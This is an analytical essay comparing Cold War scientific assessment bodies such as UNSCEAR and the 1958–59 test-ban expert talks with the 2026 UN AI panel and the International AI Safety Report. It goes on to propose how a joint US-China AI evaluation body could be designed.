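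Even so, scientific argument sometimes changed minds. Hans Bethe and Albert Latter explained that a state might hide a test by exploding the bomb in a large enough underground cavity, which would make the shock much weaker. Bethe had argued the opposite at the 1958 conference and had to admit that his calculations had been wrong. The Soviet scientists had strong political reasons to reject the theory and tried to refute it. They then conceded that it was valid on paper but doubted that it would work in practice.

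The two sides could not agree on the American seismic data. In the second week, they discovered that the Russian and English texts of the 1958 report could be read as describing different seismographs. The Americans built one to the Soviet interpretation and installed it in Oklahoma on 9 December, next to one of their own type. A small earthquake occurred within eight hours. The American type was considerably better at showing whether the ground had first moved outward or inward, the main way of telling an explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet scientists still insisted that the American test readings did not count, because the instruments had not exactly matched the ones recommended in 1958.

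They also disagreed about what to do when the evidence was unclear. The American scientists said the Soviet inspection rules would have classified two of the October 1958 nuclear explosions as earthquakes. Fedorov objected that the American rules would leave most tremors open to suspicion. The Americans admitted this and said that nobody knew enough to do better. On 18 December, after 21 meetings, the scientists submitted an agreed paper on better instruments and techniques, along with three separate national statements on everything else. Britain mostly sided with the United States but differed on the size of the seismic signals and the number of comparable earthquakes.

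The next day Fedorov attacked the American scientists' integrity in front of the diplomats. Ten days after that, Eisenhower publicly blamed the "politically guided Soviet experts". The negotiators resumed their search for a political compromise, and in 1963 they reached a treaty by leaving out underground tests.

Later research partly contradicted both sides. By 1962 American scientists had cut their estimate of the number of shallow Soviet earthquakes equivalent to an explosion of at least 19 kilotons from about 100 to 40, and of at least 2 kilotons from about 600 to 170. The Soviet scientists had been right that the American numbers were too high, whatever their reasons for saying so. But when the United States exploded a bomb 1,200 feet under New Mexico in December 1961, an estimate based on seismic signals alone would have placed it 80 miles down and outside the area open to inspection.

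Wolfgang Panofsky, who had been in the American delegation, told Congress in April 1960 that the uncertainty about small earthquakes was larger than the change the new data had made. A range as wide as UNSCEAR's would therefore probably have covered both sides' figures, but it would not have helped the negotiators much, because they needed a rule for deciding when to send inspectors.

### Which explanations survive

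| Body | What depended on its findings | How it handled uncertainty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific and Technical Committee, 1946 | Nothing directly | Kept to general conclusions | Unanimous report, no treaty |
| UNSCEAR, June 1958 | Nothing directly | Ranges and rival assumptions | Unanimous report, revised without a breach |
| Conference of Experts, summer 1958 | Inspection posts on each side's territory | Chose one system | Agreed report, in dispute within five months |
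| Technical talks, late 1959 | Inspections, mainly in the Soviet Union | Sought one rule | Agreement on instruments only |

Who supplied the evidence does little to explain these results. The United States also supplied most of the measurements in 1959, but the talks collapsed. Drawing evidence mostly from one side influenced the content of UNSCEAR's report, especially its fallout doses, but it could not make the Soviet delegation accept those figures.

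The common wish to calm the public also fails as a general explanation, because Moscow did not want to calm the public about American tests. A better argument from interests is that each government expected to be able to use the same report, as Barco and Zorin both did in December 1958. Their governments had opposed interests, but neither needed to block the text to pursue them.

Shared training was probably necessary. Without it, the Soviet scientists could not have followed the argument about cavities, let alone conceded it, and the British would have had no basis for departing from the American figures. But the scientists at the 1959 Geneva talks had at least as much training in common as the delegates to UNSCEAR, where the Soviet delegates came from a country that had recently outlawed genetics. If shared training were enough, the Geneva talks should have gone at least as well as UNSCEAR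 did.

The best evidence that the limited mandate helped comes from UNSCEAR itself. In the same week of June 1958, the same delegates, using the same evidence, agreed on the effects of radiation but split over ending tests. Neither their training nor their sources can explain the difference. However, it is not quite right to say that avoiding recommendations was what helped. India's defeated sentence was a finding rather than a recommendation, yet it still divided the committee, and the Geneva experts of 1958 managed to recommend a control system with large political consequences.

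Agreement seems to have depended more on whether a government could see that accepting a finding would require it to give something up. In the summer of 1958 the American government had not decided how much risk it would take, and its scientists agreed to a monitoring system without knowing whether Washington would accept it. By late 1959 everyone understood that the number of earthquakes would determine the number of inspectors. UNSCEAR's dose estimates never led to a comparable requirement.

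Wide estimates appear to matter more for keeping an agreement than for reaching one. The 1958 conference unanimously adopted a report that recommended a single system. The report gave a range of 20 to 100 earthquakes a year that seismographs could not distinguish from explosions of about 5 kilotons, but the system itself had no such leeway. That agreement did not survive new data, while UNSCEAR's did. The conclusion about wide estimates is only probable, because it rests on four cases that differ in several ways at once. Soviet instructions to the scientists could change it, if historians find them.

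Together these conditions also meant that a government could accept everything UNSCEAR found in June 1958 and go on testing. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all exploded more bombs before the end of the year.

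## How today's AI assessment bodies choose their experts

Two international bodies now assess artificial intelligence (AI) for governments, much as UNSCEAR assesses radiation. One is a panel of forty experts whom the UN General Assembly appointed in February 2026. The other writes the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of a summit the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Neither body may recommend policies, and both give governments less say over the text of their reports than UNSCEAR did in 1958.

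### The United Nations panel

Governments decided in September 2024 to create the panel. The UN General Assembly set its terms the following August in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which passed without a vote. The forty members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They review existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year. They may also write shorter briefs on particular subjects. The Assembly excluded military uses of AI from the panel's work.

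The Secretary-General, António Guterres, opened applications to the panel in September 2025. The UN's *FAQ* on it reports more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. Two UN agencies and the UN's digital technology office reviewed the candidates. Guterres then recommended forty people, giving "due consideration" to government nominees, and the Assembly appointed them all in one vote. About one applicant in 65 got a seat. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff are ineligible.

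Candidates for the panel had to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so. Members also promise not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. UNSCEAR's founding resolution contained neither rule. However, the Assembly did not require the panel to publish these disclosures, and it did not specify which interests would disqualify someone. Under these rules, C. E. Eddy, UNSCEAR's first chairman, would have had to disclose that he advised Australia on the safety of British nuclear tests, but he might still have got a seat.

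The limit on nationality is also a poor guide to influence. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at big American technology companies. But the panel's two Americans are both academics: Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer, retired from the University of Colorado. The four company employees must therefore hold seats that count towards other countries, much like the Dutch laboratory's scientist in Belgium's UNSCEAR delegation.

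### The vote of February 2026

The Assembly normally makes such appointments without a vote, but on 12 February 2026 the United States asked for one. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour and 2 against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. China and Russia voted in favour, as did American allies in Europe and Asia.

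Lauren Lovelace, speaking for the United States, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the United Nations to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition. The Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes her as saying "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" if authoritarian regimes might influence them and use them to promote controlled surveillance societies. She also complained of the "non-transparent way" in which the United Nations had chosen the panel's members.

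The panel cannot regulate anything, so the charge of overreach does not fit it very well. The charge fits the Global Dialogue on AI Governance better. The same resolution created this annual meeting of governments, companies and others, where the panel presents its report. The organizers of the 2027 meeting are supposed to get governments to agree on priorities for governing AI. The dialogue cannot bind anyone either, but a government that opposes international governance of AI has some reason to object to the science prepared for the dialogue. Lovelace's complaint about transparency also has some merit. The United Nations has published the selection steps and general criteria, but these do not explain why the reviewers preferred one candidate to another.

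The reason the United States waited until February to object is less clear. It let the resolution pass in August 2025, although on the same morning it demanded a vote on a text about the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it (the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). In February, it objected to the panel "as currently constituted", which suggests that the choice of members mattered. But eight days later, the White House technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, told an AI summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP (2026)), an objection that replacing a few members would not have answered.

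Ukraine abstained because of one member, Andrei Neznamov, a Russian expert on the regulation and ethics of AI. Its representative said that Neznamov had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Ukraine could not oppose him separately because the Assembly voted on the whole list. Ukraine sits with Russia on UNSCEAR, but governments openly send the scientists there, and a link to a government is a more serious objection to someone who is supposed to be independent.

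China's representative supported the panel and asked it to treat capacity-building (helping countries acquire the skills and equipment to use AI) as a "core issue". Britain's representative urged the panel's members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and to publish these procedures.

### The preliminary report

The members first met on 3 March 2026. They elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The members then wrote a report in about three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. The co-chairs briefed the Assembly on 19 June, when the European Union gave its *EU Statement* (2026), but governments had no right to approve or amend the report.

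The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) came out on 1 July, five days before the Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. According to the panel, the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China has 15 percent. The panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete had been doubling every four to seven months. The panel also found that there are no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems.

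On some subjects the members said they did not know the answer, as UNSCEAR's drafters had done. They wrote that current research does not allow a clear conclusion about AI's effects on the labour market. They also thought that AI was lowering the expertise needed to develop and use biological agents, but that the extent of the risk was poorly understood. They left out the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse because of the limit the Assembly had set.

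Their agreement was looser than UNSCEAR's. In the disclaimer they describe the report as a "broad consensus" and say that no member is expected to endorse every point. They affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably using "unilateral" to mean "unanimous". This let forty people finish quickly, but a reader cannot tell from the disclaimer who disagreed or about what. UNSCEAR's members had all accepted their 1958 report and printed their votes.

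Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, criticized the panel for this a week after publication. They noted that its mandate is to document disagreements as well as consensus. They asked it to publish what counts as consensus and how it handles minority views, which is close to what Britain had requested in February. They also asked for each member's declaration of interests and the amounts given by the donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund). Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. The panel can still respond in its first comprehensive report, due in 2027.

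The panel warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet its findings on capabilities depend heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. Tucker and colleagues criticized this reliance and wanted the panel to explain how it corrects for it. The problem resembles UNSCEAR's reliance on the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, because AI developers, like the states that tested bombs, have most of the measurements and an interest in how others interpret them.

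The panel also came close to giving advice. Its governance chapter describes a UN-based platform as "one promising option" for regular discussions between AI developers, governments and scientists. This favours the kind of UN role that Washington had just rejected, though it does not tell any government what to do. UNSCEAR's delegates also strayed into giving advice in 1958, on reducing exposure, but a scientist sent by the American government had accepted it.

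### The International AI Safety Report

After the Bletchley summit, the British government commissioned Bengio to chair the safety report. The government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first edition. Each country at the summit could nominate one person to an Expert Advisory Panel, and so could the United Nations. These advisers would meet at least twice and comment on drafts. Bengio would choose the writers and have the final say on the scope and wording. Advisers who still disagreed with the nearly final text could have their views noted in footnotes or an appendix. This resembled UNSCEAR's recorded dissent, except that the advisers had no vote.

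Governments nominated different kinds of people to advise the *International AI Safety Report*, as they had for UNSCEAR. Canada nominated its chief science adviser, Mona Nemer, and Brazil nominated a university professor, according to the UK government's page on the advisers, updated in July 2025.

For the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the advisers' role as "technical feedback only". More than 30 people, led by Bengio, wrote the report and had full discretion over its content. They made no policy recommendations and dealt mainly with "emerging risks" from the most capable systems, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work. They state that the report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or any government that supported it, so taking part does not mean accepting a particular finding.

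The list of countries that nominated advisers for the 2026 edition includes China but not the United States. The American government backed the first edition. Bengio confirmed that it commented on earlier versions of the second but declined to support the final version, for reasons that remain unclear.

The American government's absence meant mainly that the report lacked official American backing, since American experts still contributed to it. Its writers included researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Harvard and Princeton, and the companies that reviewed drafts included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Two senior advisers, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, came from Tsinghua University in Beijing.

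The writers decide the content independently, but they rely on one government for much of their support. Part of the secretariat is in the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, and the Crown owns the report. A suspicious government could object to this arrangement even if British officials did not write or edit any of the text. At the UN panel, the staff who help with drafting answer to the members on content.

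The two bodies also share some people. Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel, and two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the safety report. The UN panel cites the safety report for several claims, including the "evidence dilemma", the idea that policymakers must either act on thin evidence or wait until it may be too late. Agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker confirmation than it appears, as it was with the American and British radiation reports of 1956.

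### The dispute over government involvement

Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes a disagreement over the panel's design. The developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have a larger role in nominating experts. The richer countries strongly opposed giving governments any way to influence the panel. Both groups wanted to protect it from the big technology companies. The richer countries got most of what they wanted, the reverse of what the United States had wanted for UNSCEAR in 1955.

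Independence reduces the suspicion that governments have bargained over the facts, and makes it harder for a government to remove embarrassing evidence. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, scientists draft the summaries for policymakers, and governments then approve them line by line. Oweke notes that the panel's assessments take six to seven years and that its approval process has become harder as climate change has become more politicized. A report on AI that took that long would be badly out of date.

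Oweke, however, argues that complete isolation from governments can make scientific findings irrelevant to policymakers. The AI panel's members also had to invent their own procedures, because governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution instead. Most of the members were unfamiliar with the United Nations. In the climate panel, by contrast, a plenary of all member governments sets the rules, including those on conflicts of interest and the approval of reports.

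An early draft of the resolution provided for a committee of forty people, elected by the Assembly but serving in a personal capacity, and a separate committee of twenty experts. During the negotiations, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), written for an AI governance programme at Oxford, suggested a compromise that would give the forty seats to states instead. This council would approve a slate of 15 to 20 experts put forward by the Secretary-General. The experts would write the annual report by consensus and include all credible positions.

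The council could change the experts' wording only if two-thirds of its members agreed. It would try to adopt the final report by consensus but could also adopt it by a two-thirds vote. Any state could add a footnote stating its dissent. If all forty states voted, 27 would have to agree to change a sentence, and 14 could block the report. The United States and a dozen allies would have 13 votes, one too few to block it.

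The two-thirds rule would stop a single government from holding up the report, but it would protect the experts less well against a large bloc. Under it, the United States and its nine allies on UNSCEAR could have rewritten the 1958 report by voting together. Today the 134 developing countries make up 69 percent of the UN's membership. On a council with the same proportions, they would have about 28 seats, one more than needed to amend the text. These countries often disagree, and Morse and colleagues suggested reserving seats for each region and making it customary to include the leading AI states. Still, an American government worried about losing control would notice that other countries could outvote it.

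The proposed employment rules would also keep out some relevant expertise. The expert committee would exclude people with current ties to industry or government, although each working group could include up to three specialists with industry ties. A similar rule in the 1950s would have excluded atomic energy officials such as Eisenbud and Marley. Today, people at the companies that build the strongest AI models hold much of the knowledge about them.

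American behaviour in 2026 does not show whether leaving governments out of an assessment makes them less likely to accept it. The United States rejected the UN panel, whose members are independent of governments, but it also declined to back a safety report for which governments nominated advisers. It did agree to direct talks with China later that year, so it did not object to all international discussion of AI. A seat on a council like the one Morse and colleagues proposed might have given it more reason to stay involved, but Kratsios's blanket rejection makes this doubtful.

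The choice of design did affect what happened when the United States refused its support. An American boycott of UNSCEAR would have cut the committee off from the American delegation and probably from much of its data. But Kumar and Palmer stayed on the AI panel after their government voted against the list. Their participation does not commit the United States to the panel's findings. Nor is China committed by the participation of its two members, Song Haitao and Wang Jian, although it voted to appoint them.

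The table compares the two AI bodies and the Oxford proposal with UNSCEAR as it worked in 1958.

| | UNSCEAR, 1958 | UN AI panel, 2026 | AI Safety Report, 2026 | Oxford proposal, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who nominates** | Fifteen governments | Open call; governments may also nominate | Governments and international organizations, for advisers only | Open call; the Secretary-General proposes a slate |
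| **Who appoints** | The same governments | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Britain commissioned the chair, who leads the writers | A council of forty states |
| **Whom the experts speak for** | Formally their states, though they judged evidence as scientists | Themselves | Writers for themselves; governments' nominees only advise | Themselves; states speak through the council |
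| **What they may conclude** | Findings on radiation; recommendations only on measurement | Findings on non-military AI; no policy prescriptions | Findings on capabilities, risks and safeguards; no policy recommendations | Scientific findings on AI |
| **How they adopt a text** | Votes on disputed wording, then unanimous acceptance | Broad consensus of members | Chair and writers decide | Experts agree by consensus; the council needs two-thirds to amend or adopt |
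| **How they handle dissent** | Rejected drafts and votes in footnotes | General disclaimer | Footnotes or an appendix, under the rules for the first edition | Footnotes by states |
| **Position of the two leading powers** | United States and Soviet Union both accepted the report | China voted for the members, the United States against | China nominated an adviser; the United States did not back the report | Both should normally have council seats |

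## Designing an AI assessment that the United States and China could both accept

The United States and China now have an official dialogue on AI but no joint body of scientists. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start the dialogue in Beijing in May 2026. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, notes that the previous official talks were in May 2024. Officials held the dialogue's first meeting shortly before the September summit in Washington, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

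Late on 25 September the White House said that the two countries would meet again for the dialogue by November and would open a communication channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what the governments would have to tell each other.

The two governments used different names for the technology. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese government's English text refers to the "AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) prints both versions, which otherwise match almost word for word.

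Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. He also said that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle AI, while Xi wanted the two countries to keep the technology under human control. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism.

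Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in an interview the next day that both presidents wanted a human involved in any major military operation. He also defended limits on selling AI chips to China and called Chinese models "dangerous", according to AsiaOne's summary of the interview, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

A joint assessment would commit the two presidents to less than guardrails would. Trump could accept its findings without agreeing to regulation, and Xi could accept them without agreeing to slow Chinese development. But the dialogue's announced task is only to "exchange views on risks and benefits", so its members would still have to decide to write a joint document.

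### Where the comparison with fallout breaks down

In the 1950s, scientists in New Zealand could collect fallout on sticky paper without asking the government that had exploded the bomb. By contrast, a closed AI model runs only on computers its developer controls, so outsiders can test it only on the developer's terms. They usually cannot test an unreleased model at all.

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes the case that revived interest in the talks. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown flaws in software and would not be released publicly. Anthropic let selected organizations, none of them Chinese, use Mythos to strengthen their defences, and it refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. In July the US government was still restricting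 Mythos 5 to approved American users. A Chinese delegate would therefore have to accept some of the most important evidence on AI and hacking without being able to check it.

Open-weight models are the exception because their developers publish the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with suitable computers can then run and test the model. The developer's government cannot control who does this, just as no government could control who sampled its fallout. In the 1950s the Soviet Union was the side that published little, but today the best open-weight models are Chinese, so American scientists can examine China's leading public models more closely than Chinese scientists can examine America's.

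AI also has no equivalent of the radiation dose. A millirem meant the same thing in Moscow and Chicago, but a model's score depends on the tasks, the software tools it can use and how long the testers let it run. UNSCEAR could divide the dose from bomb tests by the dose from natural radiation, which cancelled out much of the uncertainty about radiation's biological effects. AI has no natural background level, so testers can only compare people who use a model with people who do the same task without one, and that ratio applies only to that task and those people.

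The evidence on AI also goes out of date much faster. UNSCEAR took 27 months from its first session to its first report. Strontium-90 loses only about 5 percent of its radioactivity in that time. The UN panel on AI cites a doubling time of four to seven months for the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete. At those rates, 27 months would bring:

- 2^(27/7) ≈ 14 times the original length, if it doubles every seven months;
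- 2^(27/4) ≈ 108 times, if it doubles every four months.

A committee working at UNSCEAR's pace would be describing models that hardly anyone still used.

According to the panel, the United States and China also have about 90 percent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. This limits what other countries can learn by building such systems themselves. But testing a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, so scientists elsewhere could still check the results.

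Narrower questions could address some of these problems. The body could report how named models performed on a named test on a given date, which requires no common unit of danger. Shared test methods would make results from Shanghai and California comparable. Short interim reports every three months would also keep the findings more current, since at the same doubling rates task length would grow by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.7 between reports. Foreign scientists would still be unable to examine unreleased models, which might include the most dangerous ones.

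### Seats

The Soviet Union joined UNSCEAR, where it was heavily outnumbered, partly because the Western powers would otherwise have run a study without it. China has better alternatives than the Soviet Union did. Asia Society's July 2026 analysis, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, describes China's efforts to route AI governance through the United Nations and a proposed World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. The American government voted against the UN panel and is unlikely to join a body based in Shanghai. Some participants at a recent G7 meeting discussed an American-led coalition instead, which China would be similarly unlikely to join.

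| Arrangement | American side | Chinese side | Others | What a majority takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two delegations only | 1 | 1 | 0 | Both |
| Each power brings two partners, and both approve three more states | 3 | 3 | 3 | One side plus two of the three others |
| UNSCEAR in 1955, with the Soviet side in China's column | 10 | 2 | 3 | The American side alone |

An assessment with only two delegations would be the easiest to start, because they could meet within the existing dialogue and avoid a quarrel over Taiwan like the one over China's representation in 1955. But every disagreement would be a tie, with no third delegation to suggest a compromise, as Belgium did with paragraph 54 in 1958. Other countries would also have reason to complain. Vashistha (2026) argues in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that they already have little say in how AI is built, tested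 and governed.

The nine-seat version would give the uncommitted states real influence, but agreeing on which three to include could take a year. A reasonable compromise is to begin with two delegations and ask laboratories in a few other countries to repeat the tests, without giving them a vote. If those laboratories do reliable work, their governments would have a claim to seats later.

It is normal for delegations to split by alliance over a statement about policy, but if they split that way over a test score, the system of national seats has failed, because scientists with the same data should sometimes disagree with their own side.

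### Nomination

Each government could send officials, send scientists it trusts, or let an outside body choose independent experts. Sending trusted scientists, as governments did in UNSCEAR, is probably best, because officials might not understand the tests and agreement among independent experts would not commit either government.

It is harder to say which scientists would come. The American agency with the most experience of testing frontier models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has voluntary agreements with five leading developers. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also restricts chip exports to China and tightened those limits three days before the Shenzhen meeting. A CAISI scientist would be in much the same position as Merril Eisenbud, who assessed fallout while working for the agency that made the bombs.

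CAISI also faces political pressure at home. According to Asia Society, the White House pushed out the centre's new head, Collin Burns, after four days in April 2026 because Burns had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to pause publication of its model evaluations. An American delegate from CAISI could not be sure of keeping the job after supporting a finding that the administration disliked.

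China has no equivalent agency. Its AI Safety and Development Association is a network of institutions. It does no testing itself, but several members do, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Another member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist, which would make its participation awkward. American officials have had little serious contact with scientists at these institutions.

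Accounts of the 2024 talks in Geneva differ on who attended. MacCarthy and Schonander say that the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted to politics and trade. Asia Society thinks both sides relied too much on generalists. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that China's science and industry ministries played a supporting role. Whichever account is right, each delegation needs a senior official and scientists who have run tests themselves.

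The role of company employees is harder to decide. Small teams at the leading developers have much of the expertise, but an engineer at one company has an interest in how a rival's model scores. Governments could bring these employees as advisers who explain methods and declare their employers, and let the representative decide whether to accept the text.

A designer should watch for technical members who fall silent whenever a diplomat is present. This happened to some extent at the 1958 Geneva conference, where the diplomat Tsarapkin largely decided the Eastern position. Frequent replacement of the scientists would be another bad sign.

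### Terms of reference

Commentators disagree about what the talks should aim for. MacCarthy and Schonander want a modest exchange of technical practice, without bargaining. They cite Chris McGuire, a former American official, who hopes for agreements that constrain Chinese AI development and, to a lesser degree, American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an analyst they also cite, suggests defining "red lines" on subjects such as cyber operations and the theft of models.

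The earlier cases support the modest version, at least for the scientists, since delegates agreed more easily when a finding had no visible downside for their government. A body whose test results triggered limits on chips or models would resemble the failed 1959 talks on detecting nuclear tests. Diplomats could still use the published findings to negotiate red lines elsewhere. McGuire himself wants to keep export controls out of the safety talks.

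The modest version also has a serious weakness, because a body that affects nothing may be useless. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) called the results of the earlier bilateral talks modest. The best-known sequel to those talks was the November 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, a policy each side already favoured for its own reasons.

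The two governments also worry about different dangers. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote a September essay that put threats to social stability, such as deepfakes and influence operations, first and cyber threats second. Trump's executive order of June 2026 concentrates on cyber capabilities. A mandate covering social stability would invite a dispute over censorship, since one delegation might classify as harmful what the other considered free speech.

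Cybersecurity is the obvious overlap between the two countries' concerns, but Asia Society considers it particularly sensitive because of Chinese operations against American infrastructure. It thinks chemical, biological and nuclear misuse may be an easier place to start, since neither government wants such capabilities to spread. Both subjects appear in version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the country's cybersecurity standards committee issued in September 2025.

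The terms could therefore call for dated findings on public models, covering cybersecurity and weapons-related misuse by third parties. They could let the body recommend test methods, as UNSCEAR could recommend ways of sampling, and leave release decisions, chip exports and military systems to others. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, also expects at most a narrow agreement from the two presidents.

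The subject is probably too close to something the governments are bargaining over if the delegates spend more time arguing about the mandate than running tests, or if a trade ministry starts citing the findings as automatic grounds for new restrictions.

### Evidence

Developers' own results would be the most informative source, and the body could get them quickly, but a delegation could not check its rival's figures. Reciprocal access to closed models would be better, and Chinese researchers have argued that serious evaluation requires it. In Washington, such requests look like attempts to obtain American technology, so a body that required reciprocal access would probably never meet.

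That leaves public models tested by both sides. The delegations could begin with an open-weight model as a reference sample, in the way that laboratories compare instruments by measuring the same piece of material:

1. Both sides download the same file and confirm that the copies are identical.
2. They agree on the tasks, the software tools, the time limit and the number of attempts.
3. Each runs the test in its own laboratory and seals its results.
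4. They exchange the results and look for the cause of any difference.
5. Once their results match, they use the same method on closed models that both can reach through ordinary public access.

Suppose the American laboratory scores the reference model at 62 percent and the Chinese laboratory scores it at 48 percent (both figures are invented). Because both tested the same model, the gap must come from chance or from how they ran the test. If one gave the model an hour for each task and the other gave it twenty minutes, they can rerun the test with the same time limit and settle the matter without accusing anyone. The 1959 scientists had this kind of problem with their seismographs and discovered it too late.

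To test a closed model in the final step, the scientists must send the questions to the developer's computers, so the developer could later train its next model on those questions. Each side could write half the questions, keep them secret until the day of the test and use them only once. This would cost more than a fixed test and make scores from different quarters harder to compare.

Secrecy would also limit which questions the body could use. The American order of June 2026 sets up a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities, which the Commerce Department's scientists could not share with Beijing. Tests of biological knowledge could help someone make a weapon. For cyber tests, the body could use software flaws that are already public, and in biology it could publish the method and the score while withholding the questions. There is some precedent for sharing methods this way. American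 government laboratories have evaluated Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024, and other developers are now learning the method behind the resulting safeguards.

The clearest sign of failure would be if American and Chinese scientists scored identical weights differently and nobody could explain the difference after several attempts. If they cannot agree when both sides have the full weights, they will not agree on a model that only one side can inspect.

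### Drafting and dissent

A joint secretariat could write the drafts, or the delegations could divide them. With only two countries involved, a secretariat might struggle to find staff whom both governments trusted, so dividing the work may be easier at first. Following the example of the Soviet delegation's draft on basic radiobiology, each side could start with the subject it knows best and on which the other has least reason to distrust it. China, for example, could start with methods for testing open-weight models.

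The delegates should define their terms before they measure anything. Triolo expected participants in the first official meeting to look for basic terms, "like what defines a frontier AI model", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. The delegates should also draft in English and Chinese at the same time. Mismatched Russian and English texts helped cause the dispute over seismographs, and the announcements of September 2026 already use different names for the subject.

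Reporting ranges and rival assumptions would help the delegates agree, as it did in UNSCEAR. But if they widened a range whenever they disagreed, until it covered every plausible result, readers would learn nothing from the finding. The delegates could guard against this by stating in advance which result would make them change the finding.

The best rule for disputed sentences would be to print both countries' versions with short reasons for each. This would improve on the footnotes in UNSCEAR's 1958 report, which gave the votes without reasons. Dropping disputed sentences would be the quickest way to reach agreement, but it would let each side veto awkward facts. Voting would be pointless with only two members.

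Some dissent is healthy, and what the delegations disagree about matters more than how often they disagree. Dissenting footnotes about what governments should do are to be expected. If the delegations regularly need footnotes to dispute the measurements, the shared methods are not working. A report with no dissenting footnotes may mean that the delegates removed everything worth disputing.

### Timing

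A comprehensive annual report would attract the most attention and give scientists time to examine the evidence, but it would describe models that developers had since replaced. Reports after each major model release would be the most current, but companies would then set the body's timetable. Quarterly notes of a few pages, with a longer report every year or two, seem the best compromise. Each note could carry an expiry date, after which nobody should cite it as current.

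It would be better to publish the assessment on a fixed calendar than at presidential summits. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they expected to meet again that month in Miami. A summit gives officials a reason to finish, but also a reason to hold back a finding that might spoil the occasion. A fixed calendar would make any delay visible, and repeated delays would be a sign that the governments had started to manage the results.

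### A worked example: how far open-weight models trail closed ones

This illustration uses two real estimates, but the delegations' texts and positions are invented.

The lag between two models is usually calculated as the time between the dates when each first reached the same score. If the best open-weight model first scores 70 on a test in December, and the best closed model first reached 70 in September, the open-weight model is three months behind on that test. Months are easy to understand, and using them does not require anyone to say how dangerous a score of 70 is.

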